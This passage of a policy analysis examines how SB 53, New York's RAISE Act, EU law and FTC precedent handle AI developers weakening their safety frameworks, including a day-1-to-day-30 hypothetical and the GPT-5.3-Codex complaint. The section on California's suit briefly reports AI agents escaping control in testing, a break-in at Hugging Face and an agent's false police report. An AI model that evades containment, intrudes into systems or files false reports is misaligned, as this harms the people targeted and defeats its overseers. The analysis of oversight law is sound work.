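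Spot checks can also understate the number of errors. Zhu reviewed 45 of the rows that had not been checked individually and changed only one. Later, independent runs and a blind recoding led Zhu to change 125 of the study's judgements about whether companies had announced a change. A regulator would learn more by having several models code the same revision independently and sending every disagreement to a person.

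At least one of those models should come from a company other than the developer under review. People should read every apparent weakening before the regulator acts on it, along with a sample of the changes that all the models labelled harmless, since models can miss the same problems. People should also decide the mixed cases. For example, a model can identify which situations Anthropic's new rule for internal models covers and which it drops, but deciding which matter more requires evidence about the models Anthropic is using.

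## What the law can do about a weakening

SB 53 does not forbid a developer to weaken its framework, so a weakening that a regulator finds may be legal. The act penalizes a developer for breaking its framework, for failing to publish or report what the act requires, and for making false or misleading statements. A company could halve its safeguards and still comply if it published the new text with an honest justification and still covered the ten required topics. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says the act requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and not violate it.

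### Penalties and enforcers

California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. The text that AGORA reproduces does not list skipping the yearly review among the violations that carry a penalty. If a company's framework promises a yearly review, the Attorney General could probably treat a skipped one as a breach of the framework. Otherwise, skipping the review seems to carry no penalty.

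The act also sets no standard for the justification that a company must publish with a material modification. Even a poor justification counts, and the Attorney General could probably challenge it only if it was misleading.

The act's good-faith exception covers only statements. If a company misreads its own framework and releases a model without a required safeguard, the exception may excuse the company's statement that it complied, but not the release.

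The act does not define how to count violations, so a release that lasts for months could be one violation or many. A single maximum penalty would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework, one with revenue just above $500 million.

In the EU, the same company could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Commission is the sole enforcer of these rules and that the EU Code is not binding. The AI Act is binding, and it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A weakening that leaves a serious risk without adequate safeguards can therefore violate EU law even if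 the company announces it properly and follows its revised framework exactly.

The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model, require more safeguards, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. If a company in talks with the Commission offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision. The company could not then drop them by revising its framework. California has nothing similar.

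New York's law is close to California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what the legislature had originally approved, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The higher maximum for later violations could matter for a company that repeatedly fails to publish its changes. New York is also setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which could give the state specialists who read frameworks regularly.

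### A release between two texts

Suppose a company's published framework requires an outside laboratory to test every new model for biological risk before release. On day 1 its executives approve a revised framework that makes the test optional. On day 5 the company releases a model without the test. On day 30 it publishes the revised framework and a justification, just within California's deadline.

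Whether the release was legal depends on which version was in force on day 5, and SB 53 does not settle this. Under one reading, which could be called the adoption reading, the new version applied from day 1. The act gives a company 30 days to publish after it "makes a material modification", which implies that a modification can exist before the company publishes it. The act also defines a framework as "documented" protocols, and a document can be complete before it is published.

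Under the publication reading, the old version applied until day 30. The act requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, which suggests that the developer must follow the same text it publishes. The Legislature also instructed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and it wanted the public to have timely and accurate information. Otherwise, the company's website would describe a safeguard for almost a month after the company had abandoned it.

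| Question | Adoption reading | Publication reading |
|---|---|---|
| Did the release on day 5 breach the framework? | No | Yes |
| What if the company never publishes the new version? | It has failed to publish, but the release was lawful | It has failed to publish, and the release was a breach |
| Does publishing on day 30 cure the release? | There is nothing to cure | No, but later releases can follow the new version |

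The adoption reading fits the 30-day clause better, and a court would probably find it hard to explain that clause away. But this reading invites abuse, because after a bad release executives could claim they had already decided to drop the test. The Attorney General should at least ask for a dated text and proof that the people authorised to change the framework had approved it, since an informal understanding among staff would not be a documented protocol.

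On day 5, the company must publish a report on the new model that summarises its risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. Readers who compared that report with the framework on the website would conclude that the company had skipped a required test. Even on the adoption reading, the company would risk a penalty for a misleading statement if it announced that it had followed "our framework" without mentioning the new version.

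A later revision should not cure an earlier breach on either reading. If the executives had approved the new version on day 10, the release on day 5 would still have broken the old one, and nothing in the act makes a revision retroactive. The company could argue for a smaller penalty because it corrected the mismatch quickly. It might also cite *Clearwater*, where the Forest Service avoided an injunction by doing its overdue review during the lawsuit. But the Forest Service had done the missing work, whereas this company would only have deleted the requirement. However, a revision can end a continuing breach. If the company had been skipping monthly tests that the old framework required for released models, it would stop being in breach once a new version without that requirement applied.

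Companies can close this gap themselves. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect. A company with that promise in its statutory framework would have to publish any change before relying on it.

New York also gives developers 30 days to publish a material modification and its justification, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. An earlier text could have avoided the problem by requiring developers to publish their safety plans before releasing models. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final text dropped this requirement.

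Under the EU Code, the company must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. If day 1 is a Monday, the deadline is the following Monday, day 8. The release on Friday, day 5, can still come before the company notifies the regulator, but the regulator sees the change about three weeks before the public in California does. The Code also calls for a report on the model by the time it goes on the market, with limited room for delay, and the missing outside test should be apparent in that report.

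The EU's wording favours the adoption reading, since the deadline starts when the company confirms the new version. The choice between the readings matters less in the EU, because the Commission can ask whether the company adequately reduced the biological risk, and the new version is no defence if it did not.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project publicly alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required for models with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had not yet published the separate framework it now designates for SB 53, so the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for the document the law required it to follow.

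OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" because it read the rule as requiring the safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. It said that proxy tests and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that the model lacked this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

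OpenAI put its clarification in the model's safety report. If the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI's defence depends on whether the original words can be read that way. If it narrowed the rule, it was probably a material modification, and OpenAI should have published a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The good-faith exception would help OpenAI defend its statement that it complied, but not if a court decided that the framework required the safeguards.

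Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release. Under the act, OpenAI could have rewritten the sentence a week earlier, published the change with a justification, and released the same model with the same safeguards. That would have removed most of the legal complaint without making the public any safer.

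The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog with a good argument about the text has no direct way to get a court to rule on it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53.

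In the complaint's opening pages, the state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". These allegations resemble two violations of SB 53: making a misleading statement about managing risk and failing to follow the framework. But internal policies can include much more than a published framework, and in those pages the state does not identify the Preparedness Framework as the source of the promises it says OpenAI broke.

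The state had good reasons to rely on older laws. Under SB 53, the state would have to connect OpenAI's statements to the act's narrow definition of catastrophic risk or to compliance with the framework. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices generally, and lets a judge order a company to change its practices. Its penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but courts have often counted a separate violation for each person misled. SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so OpenAI cannot easily argue that the newer act replaced them.

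A case like this could also rest indirectly on SB 53, because violating another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The Attorney General could treat a breach of a safety framework as such a practice and ask for an injunction. Private plaintiffs might try the same if they had lost money or property. In 2013 California's Supreme Court let bank customers use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce federal disclosure rules, even though they could not sue under those rules directly. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but that does not clearly rule out an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law.

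Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, had already sued five developers under the Unfair Competition Law on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. Its opening allegations, like those in the state's complaint, concern dangerous conduct more than revisions to a framework.

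The state's case may still affect how companies revise frameworks. If a court finds that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and sandboxes were actionable, companies will have a stronger reason to correct their public statements before loosening a safeguard. They will still be free to loosen it openly, unless the result is itself an unfair practice or a nuisance.

The complaint also shows how hard it is to investigate a developer. OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. To establish when a company adopted a weaker safeguard, an investigator would need the kind of internal records that the state says it did not get.

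### What the Federal Trade Commission has done about quiet changes

Federal consumer law has a closer precedent for the 30-day gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme Hooked on Phonics. The company's privacy policy had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. According to the FTC, Gateway began renting this information, including details about customers' children, to marketers in April 2003 but did not revise the policy until June. It then applied the new policy to information it had collected under the old one.

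The FTC alleged that Gateway had deceived customers by renting out their data while its policy promised not to, and that applying the new policy to old data was unfair. Gateway had also promised to notify customers of changes, so the FTC alleged that failing to do so was also deceptive. Gateway settled, giving up the $4,608 it had earned and agreeing to get customers' consent before applying material changes to data it already held.

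The FTC later made similar allegations against Facebook and the genetic testing company 1Health.io. In February 2024, its staff warned AI companies that it could be unfair or deceptive to start using customers' data for AI training and disclose this only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms. Settlements and staff warnings show companies what the agency is prepared to challenge, though they are not court rulings.

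The deception theory could apply to some safety promises. A company that drops an outside test on day 1 but leaves its promise to run the test on its website until day 30 is in much the same position as Gateway between April and June. A company that promises to log every change and then omits one has also broken a promise about notice. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to affect customers' decisions. That seems plausible for a hospital choosing a model supplier, but harder to show for people who use a chatbot and have never heard of its maker's safety framework.

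The theory of unfair retroactive change applies less well to safety policies. Gateway's customers had already handed over their data and could not take it back, while a new safety policy mostly governs future models, and customers who dislike it can leave. People endangered by a weaker safeguard may not be customers, so they cannot avoid the harm by leaving. But the FTC would have to show that the change was likely to cause them substantial injury that outweighed any benefits, which is difficult to prove for a catastrophe that has not happened.

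Neither theory would normally stop a company from clearly announcing a weakening before applying it. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. CSIS notes that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, so an ambitious federal case about safety frameworks looks unlikely for now. California, however, can make similar arguments under its own Unfair Competition Law without waiting for the FTC.

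### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin reports that OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. The amendments, as reported, would not restrict changes to frameworks, but a developer could not remove a statutory monitoring duty by editing its own policy.

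The recommendations California's governor released in November go much further. They call for state baseline standards and for independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI models to design their own successors.

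California has already set up part of a verification system. Under SB 813, signed in September, the state will certify independent organisations to review AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. According to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the verification organisations will make recommendations about the risks they find, which is weaker than a power to block a release. Verifiers also need a standard to check against. If that standard is only the company's own framework, the company can make the check easier to pass by weakening the framework.

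A baseline standard would limit how far a company could lawfully weaken its framework. Suppose a company's framework promised two outside biological tests before every release. Without a baseline, the company can lawfully drop both. If California required one, the company could still drop the other, but dropping both would break state law regardless of its framework. A court would not need to decide whether the old or new version applied on day 5, and a badly written changelog would matter much less.

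The baseline would have to be specific to work this way. If a rule required "appropriate" testing, the company and the state would argue over what "appropriate" means, and wording like that already makes frameworks hard to enforce. A low baseline could also encourage careful companies to do less, as Microsoft did when it cut its framework discussions to the legal minimum.

State standards can also become outdated, which is why AEI prefers to start with mandatory transparency. A statute could specify what a test must establish, such as whether a model gives novices real help with a biological weapon, rather than prescribe particular tests, and let an agency update the accepted methods. The statute would also need to require the agency to review those methods when new evidence casts doubt on them. Otherwise a company could pass an obsolete test and present the state's approval as evidence that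 its model was safe.

A baseline also would not replace rules about revision, because companies will still make promises above the minimum, some of them about dangers the state has not yet addressed. The Legislature could settle the timeline problem by making a weakening take effect only when the company publishes it. An exception could let companies immediately replace a safeguard that turned out to be dangerous. None of the main recommendations in the governor's summary addresses that problem.

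Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, wants Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using existing powers. Ziosi and co-authors also argue that California should go further than SB 53 and needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

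Congress could displace any of these state rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The federal law Amodei proposed in November would require risk assessments and outside testing, so developers could not remove those duties by revising their frameworks. But a federal law that preempted the states and required only a published framework would leave developers as free to weaken their frameworks as they are in California now.
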